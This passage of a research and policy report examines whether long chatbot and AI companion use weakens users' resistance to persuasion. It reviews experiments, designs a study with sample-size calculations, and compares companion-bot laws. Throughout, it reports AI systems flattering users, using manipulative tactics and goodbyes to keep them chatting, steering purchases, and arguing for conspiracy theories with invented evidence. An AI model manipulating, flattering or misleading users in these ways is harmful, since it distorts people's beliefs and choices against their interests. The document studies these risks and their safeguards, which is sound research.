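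A label can even make people less guarded, as it did in Lu and Tormala's experiments, where people thought AI was less intent on persuading them. Orchinik and Rand warned people that somebody may have told the AI to persuade them. This corrects that impression, which may be why the warning worked when a plain label didn't.

Disclosing a commercial motive hasn't reliably protected people either. In the experiments on sponsored products, shoppers bought about as many of them with a "Sponsored" label as without one, and disclosing the bank's interest made no difference in Herweg's experiment with index funds. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another shopping experiment in which people who noticed the steering still often chose the promoted product. Someone who has no other information about two kettles can't work out which is better from knowing that the chatbot favours one of them.

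### After an hour or a month

None of these AI experiments lasted longer than about 40 minutes, and people read the warnings in the same session as the chat. We therefore don't know whether a warning still works after two hours of role-play or a month with an AI companion. The older research suggests that how much time passes matters less than what people do during it, since the effects of inoculation can last for weeks but a few minutes of arithmetic can cancel a warning.

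Repeating the warning helps people remember it, but they also learn to ignore alerts they see often. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that changing an alert's appearance can slow this down.

A chatbot's agreement may be the hardest thing to warn people about. In the Paris and presentation tasks, people followed the chatbot most often when it flattered them (77% of the time), and they flagged only 4% of the flattering messages.

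## How to test for weakened resistance

Researchers already test whether chatbots can change people's minds, but they usually measure opinions straight after one short conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models this way in two experiments with 19,145 people, and the median conversation had seven turns. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by about 14.

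Results like these help rank models by how persuasive they are, but participants in these experiments are fresh when the persuasion starts. The experiment with 5- and 15-minute chats did vary what came before the message, but that message made no claim for people to judge.

### What companies and governments test

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes one of the most detailed tests, a set of nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, split money between two investment funds or chose between two invented food supplements. Some discussed the choice for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to argue for one side, while others read one-sided cards. Participants then rated the options again and could act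 on their choice, for instance by giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, with some participants. With others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. In the policy debates, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic with the first instruction and 8.8% with the second, but on most measures the two versions didn't differ detectably in how often they changed people's opinions or actions. This is a problem for tests that only count a model's attempts to persuade. For example, FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that four models in August 2025 nearly always attempted persuasion on controversial and conspiratorial topics, but this is weak evidence of how many people would have believed them.

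Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory danger level for models that can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model". That wording could cover months of use. But Google DeepMind (2026) says it builds its testing for manipulation on experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues, in which each person had a single conversation. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings future studies could cover.

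To reach Anthropic's higher danger level for manipulation, a model must build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model ran influence campaigns on simulated social media for several simulated weeks. A version with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, within the range for the higher level. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because Claude also played the people it was trying to influence, and only tests with humans can show whether someone comes to trust a model or whether a change of belief lasts.

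OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still exploratory. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand. A safety researcher outside the company also told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. OpenAI does test how its models respond when users under 18 may be becoming emotionally reliant on them, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better scores than for the previous model. These scores rate the model's replies, so they can't show whether a teenager has become less critical of what it tells them.

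In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and three universities measured actions as well as opinions by asking people to sign real petitions. The conversations with AI lasted seven minutes on average. None of these tests compares how people respond to the same message after short and long use of AI.

### An experiment with jam jars

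To test whether people are easier to persuade after 90 minutes with a chatbot than after ten, researchers could first ask several thousand adults what they think of various proposals, including a refundable deposit on glass jars. A few days later, they would randomly assign each person to a short or a long chat, and to a plain or an absorbing one. In the plain version, the chatbot would help plan a garden. In the absorbing version, it would play the gardener in a murder mystery set in the same garden, with the user as the detective. Neither version would mention jars, shops or recycling.

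At the end of the chat, the chatbot shows a random half of each group the probe message, a fixed 200-word argument for jar deposits. The other half see a neutral text of the same length about how factories make glass. Everyone then rates the proposal from 0 to 100. Resistance has weakened if the probe message, compared with the neutral text, raises ratings more after the long chats than after the short ones.

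Jar deposits would affect most people's shopping, so participants have some reason to think about the arguments, but changing their minds won't hurt them. Researchers could control an invented issue more easily, but people might not bother to scrutinise claims about it, as with Gilbert's sentences about Monishnas.

A fixed probe also avoids a problem with most chatbot experiments. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that researchers can't hold a chatbot's side of the conversation constant, because it responds to each person differently. In an experiment with DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories, one paragraph of instructions led to about 1.4 million words of replies. The garden chats would also vary, but resistance would be measured with the same message for everyone.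 The researchers would still need to check that the chatbot agreed with users about equally often in every version, or they might mistake an effect of sycophancy for an effect of length.

#### Lost scrutiny or greater trust

If the probe works better after a long chat, people may be scrutinising it less or have come to trust the chatbot more. The researchers can help separate these explanations by writing a strong and a weak version of the probe. The strong version might report how many jars shoppers return in places that already have deposits, while the weak one might argue that rows of returned jars would look cheerful. Before the experiment, other people should read both versions to confirm that the weak one is easier to refute.

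| Effect of the long chat | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| People scrutinise less | More persuasive | No more persuasive, perhaps less |
| People trust the chatbot more | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| People are too tired to take in the message | Less persuasive | Less persuasive |
| People scrutinise more | Less persuasive | As persuasive or more |

Real results may be less clear-cut, because people who trust a source may also stop scrutinising what it tells them. It would help to show some people the same probe attributed to an unfamiliar website. Tiredness should make the website more persuasive too, but trust in the chatbot shouldn't.

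#### A warning and a second questionnaire

Some people in the long chats should also read a warning at the start that chatbots can be one-sided and may try to persuade them. If the probe persuades them as much as it persuades people who weren't warned, the warning didn't work. The researchers could repeat the warning to some of them just before the probe to check whether they had forgotten it. A warning that makes people more discerning should mostly reduce the effect of the weak version of the probe, while one that makes them distrust everything should reduce the effect of both versions.

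A month later, the researchers would ask about jar deposits again in a questionnaire that doesn't mention the first study. If the long chats made people think less carefully, more of the probe's effect should have disappeared in the long-chat group, because opinions formed with little thought tend not to last.

#### Weeks of use

The same design can test repeated use if researchers randomly assign people to one day or four weeks of short daily chats before the probe. Some people in each group need to get the neutral text. This would supply the comparison missing from Kalla's eight-week trial. Each person should see the probe only once, because an argument may work differently the second time. Researchers can study attachment by assigning people to a warm or a cold chatbot and measuring how attached they become, since they can't assign attachment itself.

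### How many people it would take

Random differences between people can easily hide a small loss of resistance. Rearranging the formula for the smallest reliably detectable change gives the number of people, n, that each of four equal groups needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d points, where σ is how much people's ratings typically vary:

n = (2.8 × 2σ ÷ d)²

If σ is 15 points and d is 2 points, n is 42², or 1,764 people in each group. The four groups (short or long chat, with probe or neutral text) need about 7,000 people in total.

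| Smallest weakening to detect | People per group | People in all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pp | 7,056 | 28,224 |
| 2 pp | 1,764 | 7,056 |
| 3 pp | 784 | 3,136 |
| 5 pp | 283 | 1,132 |

An experiment with 290 people per group, about the size of the one with 5- and 15-minute chats, could reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more. A 5-point loss of resistance would be very large. In the British experiments with 200-word political messages, the text alone moved people by about 7 points, so a 5-point loss would make such a message about 70% more persuasive. A 2-point loss would make it nearly 30% more persuasive, which still seems large enough to matter.

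The figure of 15 points applies if the researchers use the first questionnaire to predict people's later ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation left after that prediction is 25 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 15 points. Without the first questionnaire, σ would be 25 points and each group would need 4,900 people.

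Without adding anyone, the researchers can give half the people in each group the plain chat and half the absorbing one. This is enough to measure the average effects of length and absorption. But testing whether length weakens resistance more in absorbing chats than in plain ones would take about 28,000 people to detect a 2-point difference, because the researchers would be comparing two differences of differences, each based on only half the sample.

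Using separate weak and strong versions of the probe brings the number of groups to six. Adding two more groups of long-chat users who read the warning, one with a probe and one with the neutral text, brings it to eight, or about 14,100 people. Other researchers have recruited samples of this size. Time is the bigger burden, since five of the eight groups chat for 90 minutes. Participants would chat for about 14,000 hours in total, nearly seven times as much as in the petition experiments.

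If the study measured an effect of zero, the researchers could still rule out a loss of 2 points or more, because with 1,764 people in each of the four basic groups, the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way. They would be much less certain about the results of the questionnaire a month later. If only 40% of the effect remained by then, a 2-point difference would have shrunk to 0.8 points, and detecting that would take about 11,000 people per group.

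### Measuring scrutiny

Ratings measure how far people moved, but not how carefully they thought. That can be assessed by thought listing, in which people write down the thoughts they had while reading the probe. Someone who doesn't know which chat each person had then marks each thought as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. Thought listing is best done after people have rated the proposal, because asking for thoughts first may prompt objections they wouldn't otherwise have had, but people may then list thoughts that justify their rating. Wardle and colleagues suggest having people think aloud instead, which relies less on memory but could make them read more carefully than usual.

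#### Objections in transcripts

If people can reply to the probe, researchers can also count the objections they type. Wardle and colleagues read the DebunkBot transcripts and found that resistance was especially important among the people most invested in a conspiracy theory. Some rejected the chatbot without addressing its evidence. One thought the chatbot believed anything it was told, and another complained of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Researchers who looked only for counterarguments would record these people as offering no resistance, so they should code doubts about the source separately.

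Transcripts also leave out objections that people keep to themselves. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the median participant typed 68 words per conversation, while the chatbot wrote 614. Ten words a turn leaves little room to object, and a tired user may type even less while staying just as sceptical. Researchers could therefore compare the share of a person's comments that are objections, as well as the number of objections.

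#### Planted errors and sources

A more direct test is to hide mistakes in a text and ask people to mark anything that looks wrong. For example, a text on recycling might say that 30 of 120 shops, or 40%, have joined a scheme, when the correct figure is 25%. The text also needs plenty of correct statements, to show whether people can tell them from errors. If a text has 5 errors and 15 correct statements, two readers might each find 4 errors, but one might also mark 1 correct statement and the other 10. The first reader is much better at telling the two apart. People should do this test after rating jar deposits, because looking for mistakes first will make them more suspicious of the probe.

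This measure can still miss some resistance, as flagging did in the experiment with the barking cartoon dog.

Researchers can also record whether people check a claim by opening a link to the evidence behind it. Participants in Google DeepMind's experiments couldn't check anything elsewhere, because the researchers had invented the charities and barred people from leaving the browser window. That was reasonable for a test of persuasion, but a test of scrutiny should make checking easy. If few people open the link after either chat, researchers will learn little about whether length made a difference.

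#### Real choices

People might approve of jar deposits but do nothing about them, or sign a petition without being convinced. The researchers could therefore let participants donate part of their bonus to a real reuse charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* shows why such choices need separate analysis. That study counted a signature only if people went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. In the first of its two experiments, conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points and donations by about 8p.

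The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of models and instructions, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. Both estimates are very imprecise because there were so few versions to compare. Their approximate 95% confidence intervals run from −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, respectively, so a moderate link is still possible.

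Other results give better reason to think that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the second experiment, telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions also changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had.

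If donations rose after the long garden chats, the extra money might come from people who had always liked the idea of jar deposits and needed only a reminder to give. That wouldn't show that they had stopped scrutinising arguments, so the researchers should look separately at people who opposed deposits in the first questionnaire. They should also expect less precision, because a yes-or-no choice varies a lot between people. With 1,764 people per group and about half of them donating, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 7 percentage points or more.

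### Who takes part and who leaves

More people will give up on a 90-minute chat than on a 10-minute one, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose the probe moves half of all participants by 10 points and the other half by 2, whatever the length of the chat. If everyone stays, the average shift is 6 points. If half of the hard-to-persuade people leave the long chat before the probe, the average among those who remain is about 7.3 points. The researchers would then report that the long chat weakened resistance by 1.3 points, even though nobody had become easier to persuade.

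To reduce this problem, researchers could tell everyone about the long chat beforehand and randomise only those who agree to do it. If people leave early, researchers could pay them to read the assigned text and give a final rating, then analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to. This keeps the groups comparable, but it would make any effect look smaller because the long-chat group would include some people who left after 20 minutes.

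Paid participants may also be bored by a long chat that would absorb someone who stays up with an AI companion by choice. A second experiment could recruit people who already chat for hours and ask a random half of them to stop after ten minutes one evening. Everyone would then read the probe. Participants would be using a chatbot they had chosen, but the researchers would have less control over its replies, and the people asked to stop early might be annoyed.

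A simulated user doesn't get tired after 90 minutes, so language models can't fully replace human participants, though they would be far cheaper. In Google DeepMind's tests, the persuading model also used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than with people. Researchers could still use simulations to prepare, running thousands of garden chats to check that the gardener never brings up jars and stays equally agreeable throughout.

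### Protecting participants

The researchers must not leave people misinformed, lonely or attached to a chatbot that is about to disappear. Jar deposits are a fairly safe subject, and a murder mystery is safer than a pretend romance. With these precautions, the experiment can't show directly whether someone would stop taking their medicine after months of talking to a companion chatbot.

After an experiment, researchers normally debrief participants by explaining its purpose and correcting anything false. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written instructions and a compulsory quiz to make sure people understood. Wardle and colleagues warn that much of the guidance on debriefing assumes people saw one false article or post. A chatbot can keep reinforcing a belief over many turns, so they suggest stronger corrections and follow-up checks. They also worry that people who resist a chatbot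 may find the argument annoying and become more attached to a false belief than before.

Debriefing is difficult to combine with a second questionnaire a month later. If the researchers explain on the first day that the case for jar deposits was one-sided, they may undo the effect they want to measure. If they wait, people spend a month with whatever the probe made them believe. The researchers could use only true statements in the probe and explain its one-sidedness after the second questionnaire. They should correct the planted errors on the first day.

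Consent matters even when the topic is harmless. Wardle and colleagues criticise an experiment in which researchers used chatbots to persuade people on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without permission. Researchers should tell participants in the garden study beforehand that a chatbot may try to influence them, although this mild warning could make everyone more resistant.

Researchers also need to protect the transcripts. In 90 minutes, people may mention an illness or a divorce, even while planning a garden, and these details can identify them even after their names are removed. Publishing every conversation would let others check the coding but could expose participants. Wardle and colleagues recommend tiered access. For example, researchers might publish the ratings for anyone to use but require an application to read the conversations.

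## What designers and lawmakers can do

Lawmakers have acted without waiting for an experiment like the one with jam jars. Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws mainly aim to protect children and prevent suicide, so a rule may be worth having even if it doesn't help people resist persuasion.

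### Breaks and time limits

A break could help if long sessions tire people or absorb them so much that they stop arguing back. Someone who puts the phone down for ten minutes may think of an objection or ring a friend.

New York's rule, published in New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), covers all users of AI companions. California's SB 243, published in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires break reminders only for users the company knows are under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, Adam's Law, in September 2026. Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that even OpenAI supported it. The law's text, published by CalMatters (2026), sets time limits that only a parent can change. Companies that don't check ages must apply those limits to everyone.

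Washington will require more frequent reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that companies in China must give reminders to users who show signs of dependence or addiction.

| Rule | Users | Reminder or limit | In force |
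|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Everyone | "Not human" notice at the start (once a day is enough) and every 3 hours | Now |
| California, SB 243 | Known under-18s | Break and "not human" reminder every 3 hours | Since January 2026 |
| California, Adam's Law | Under-18s | 1 hour per session and 2 hours a day | From July 2027 |
| Washington | Under-18s | Reminder every hour | From January 2027 |
| China | People showing signs of dependence | Reminder every 2 hours of continuous use | Since July 2026 |

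OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) describes how Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours a day and moved to end their open-ended chats.

A three-hour reminder will miss many of the conversations that worry people. In the chat logs of people with delusions, the typical conversation had only 14 messages. A user who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every evening spends more than 17 hours a week with it and never reaches the three-hour mark. SB 243 also doesn't define how long a pause must be to reset the three-hour count.

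Even when a reminder appears, it may not stop many people. The closest test comes from online gambling, where Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths in 2015 compared two pop-up messages shown to slot-machine players after 1,000 games in a row. Only 0.67% of players stopped after a plain message, compared with 1.39% after one that also told them few people play for so long. Chatbot users could be readier to stop, since gamblers may be trying to win back losses.

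A fixed limit doesn't depend on the user's decision, so it should do more to shorten sessions. But shorter sessions may not preserve resistance to persuasion. In the experiment with 5- and 15-minute chats, the extra ten minutes made no detectable difference to how well a manipulative goodbye worked, though no one chatted for hours.

The case for limits rests more on well-being than on persuasion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey that followed Character.AI users over time, found that sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. But people who were already getting lonelier may have turned to the chatbot, so the finding doesn't show that limits would help.

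In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to either a companion chatbot or word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group reported having used the chatbot again, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. Companion chatbots don't seem to be habit-forming for everyone, though people who seek one out may respond differently from people who were assigned one.

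Limits also take companionship away from people who have little of it, perhaps late at night when nobody else is awake. Adam's Law applies its two-hour limit to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches it with one company can switch to another company's chatbot.

### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, state lawmaker Alex Bores says people know a companion is an AI but start to react as if it were human. He expects New York's notice to interrupt their growing attachment. All twelve state laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

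Most companion users already know they are talking to an AI. Labeling political messages as AI-generated did little to make them less persuasive, and AI labels can make people less guarded.

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo think that reminding users they're talking to a chatbot could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper of February 2026. A lonely user who reads that their only confidant isn't human may feel more alone. The harm probably depends on the subject, so the same reminder might be fine in a chat about football. The researchers also worry that people may confide more in a chatbot after being reminded that it is a machine, although the law doesn't protect what they tell it as it protects what they tell a doctor (WUWM, 2026).

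That would be a problem for Bores' theory, but an opinion paper can't establish how often it happens. Companies could find out legally. New York requires a notice at least every three hours, so a company could randomly assign users to get notices every hour or every three hours, then compare their loneliness, what they disclose and how they respond to a probe message.

Adam's Law may also produce some evidence, because large companies will need independent audits by 2029 that document how they tested their safeguards. However, the reports submitted to the state will be confidential, and companies will only have to publish a summary.

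Stopping the chatbot from claiming to be a person may work better. In the four-week British trial, users of the warm versions, which claimed to have feelings, became more inclined to think AI is conscious. Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from making such claims to children. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 bans such claims to under-18s, along with flattery, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

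Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted there, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". California's rule is narrower and covers only praise that is excessive for the context. Neither rule clearly covers agreement without praise. For example, a chatbot could avoid all flattery and still tell a teenager that their classmates are indeed plotting against them.

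### Warnings when the subject changes

Someone who knows that a character is software may still believe what it says about antidepressants. A notice would be more useful if it explained that the chatbot can be wrong or one-sided, and appeared when the chat turned to health, money or politics. If a role-play character started to criticise the user's antidepressants two hours in, the user would see the warning then, instead of having to remember it from the start.

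There is fairly good evidence that warnings and alerts help in short chats. A general warning cut political persuasion by between a quarter and a half, and alerts during a chat helped people avoid choosing a worse hotel. Software can also detect a change of subject more easily than it can detect manipulation.

People will soon ignore a warning that appears every time someone mentions a headache. It could also put them off good advice, such as ringing the doctor. Designers could reserve the warning for advice that might do serious harm if wrong, like stopping a medicine or moving savings, and test whether people who see it still accept sound recommendations.

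### Shorter and slower replies

Shorter, slower replies would give people more chances to object. When an AI had to write this way, it was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters.

The same limits on length and speed also removed two-thirds of the AI's factual claims, so a rule like this could deprive people of good arguments while protecting them from bad ones. Few users would tolerate waiting a minute and a half for each reply. Shortening replies without slowing them would inconvenience users less, and they could ask for more detail. But the experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell from it whether shorter replies alone would be enough.

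### Letting people leave

China's rules require a service to stop promptly when any user asks to leave, and forbid it from delaying them by continuing the conversation. In California, Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to ensure that chatbots don't discourage children from taking breaks. It also requires push notifications to be off by default.

These rules place almost no burden on users. They target a tactic that kept people chatting longer in experiments, but researchers have not shown that it makes people easier to persuade.

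A strict rule on clean exits could do harm when a user writes about suicide and then says goodbye, because the chatbot should not simply go quiet. China's rules also require companies to intervene when someone's life is in danger, and any law on clean exits needs a similar exception.

### Selling and advocacy

A companion that earns money from recommendations could exploit its user's fondness for it. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Washington's law forbids companions to ask minors for gifts or purchases by presenting them as necessary to keep the relationship going. Adam's Law has a similar rule. It also bans advertising that uses personal information from a child's chats, but allows labelled advertisements based on interests the child mentions in the current session.

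Disclosure did little to protect people in the experiments with sponsored products and index funds, which is a reason to ban paid promotion within the conversation instead of just labelling it. A ban would disadvantage people who use free companions, since advertising may fund them.

For adults, the law mostly targets manipulation in general. The EU AI Act has banned manipulative and deceptive techniques since February 2025, but only where they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban probably doesn't cover persuading a user to buy a more expensive kettle. China bans emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. The fines are small, at most about $30,000, but authorities can also order a company to stop the service. New York can fine companies up to $15,000 a day for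 breaking its AI companion law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

Political advocacy is harder to regulate. Users sometimes ask a chatbot to assess a tax proposal, and a ban on answering would deprive them of useful information. A narrower rule could bar companies from using AI companions to promote causes the user hasn't asked about. The evidence for such a rule is weaker than the evidence for limits on selling. Eight weeks of hidden political argument barely changed participants' views, though many of them may never have encountered it.

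### A requirement to be accurate

Even alert users can rarely check a statistic in the middle of a chat, so it would help if the chatbot didn't invent any. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

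| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, one person went from 49% to 99% sure that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft.

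Telling the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the harmful effect by almost two-thirds and had no detectable effect on debunking. In about 15% of the conversations, the chatbot stopped arguing for the theory as instructed, often because the facts it presented led it to argue against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it still argued for the theory, but its effect was about 64% of what it had been without the instruction to be accurate.

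Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the chatbot changing sides, but judging by their figures, these changes seem to account for closer to half of it. If the 15% of people whose chatbot changed sides would otherwise have moved 11.9 points towards the theory, the change made a difference of about 26 points for each of them. Averaged over everyone, that is 3.9 points of the total 7.4-point improvement.

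The instruction can't prevent a chatbot from misleading people with true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the ordinary GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points, close to its overall average. It could stress suggestive facts and omit the context that explained them, much as the chatbot did in the simulations of delusional spirals. An accuracy rule therefore needs to cover the overall impression as well as each claim, but an impression is much harder to check and, in politics, easier to dispute. The rule would also have to exempt fiction, because characters sometimes need to lie.

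In the last experiment, researchers told four newer models to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory anyway, and belief fell by 14 points. Companies can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but they can't count on a model doing so by default.

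Correcting the false beliefs also worked. In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, the person who had become 99% sure about chemicals from aircraft ended at 10%. But the correction came immediately, before anyone had built on the false belief or told friends about it. Correction may be harder when someone has believed an AI companion for months.

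People who trusted AI more shifted their views further in both directions, while frequent users of AI shifted theirs less. The result for frequent users is slight evidence against the idea that using AI weakens resistance to persuasion, although these people may have been harder to persuade before they used a chatbot.

### A second opinion without the history

When a chatbot misleads someone at home, nobody debriefs them afterwards. The interface might do part of that job by sending the chatbot's advice, such as "stop taking your tablets", to a second model that has no access to the conversation, then showing the user any disagreement.

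Such a check should help if the conversation history itself distorts a chatbot's advice. Some evidence suggests it does, since models given more of a delusional conversation behaved worse than models given less of it. But that evidence covers only what models write, so a trial would have to show that users consider the second opinion at all. Users who are fond of a companion chatbot may trust it over an unfamiliar one.

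*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) tested a more modest check, in which the model checks whether a remembered detail is still valid and welcome before using it. Two AI judges preferred the resulting replies overall, but no users rated them. The same model also did the checking with the same history, so whatever had biased its advice could also bias the check.

Users can get a rough second opinion by opening a new chat, if the chatbot doesn't carry over its memory. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed had done this to start a new task, and didn't want an old personal problem to come up in it. Adam's Law requires memory between conversations to be off by default for children, but companies with effective protections against memory weakening their safety measures can leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds.

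Removing the history also removes facts that matter. A second model that doesn't know about a user's penicillin allergy might approve a dangerous prescription. The first model could summarize the relevant facts, but its summary might include its own distortions.

False alarms are another problem. In one week of conversations with Claude, about 760 in every million had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. Suppose a second model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Per million conversations, it would raise 684 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones, so about 94% of its alarms would be wrong. If it reviewed only high-risk advice, and 5% of that advice was bad, about 83% of its alarms would be right. A fresh-context check therefore makes the most sense for a few kinds of decision, such as stopping a medicine.

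### Which measures have the best evidence

The table ranks the measures by how strong the experimental evidence is that they reduce unwanted influence. It leaves out other benefits, so a low ranking isn't a reason to repeal a rule that protects children in some other way.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy requirement | Cut the shift towards conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds | True facts can still mislead |
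| 2 | Limits on selling | Chatbots steered people's purchases and investments, and disclosure didn't help | No tests with long-term companions |
| 3 | Warnings at risky moments | Warnings and alerts reduced influence in short chats | May fade, or put people off good advice |
| 4 | Shorter, slower replies | Removed an AI's lead over coached debaters | Removed facts as well |
| 5 | Clean exits | Manipulative goodbyes kept people chatting | No evidence about beliefs |
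| 6 | Fresh-context checks | Models behaved better with less of a delusional history | No trial with users |
| 7 | Breaks and time limits | Plausible, but ten extra minutes made no detectable difference | No trial with chats lasting hours |
| 8 | "Not human" notices | AI labels didn't reliably reduce persuasion | May hurt lonely users |

Limits on selling rank second and warnings third, but that order is debatable. Researchers have tested warnings directly, while the evidence for limits on selling comes from comparing chatbots that promote a product with chatbots that don't. This report ranks the limits higher because they remove the cause of the influence, whether or not the user notices it. Breaks could rise several places if an experiment with 90-minute chats found that people became easier to persuade by the end and recovered after a rest.
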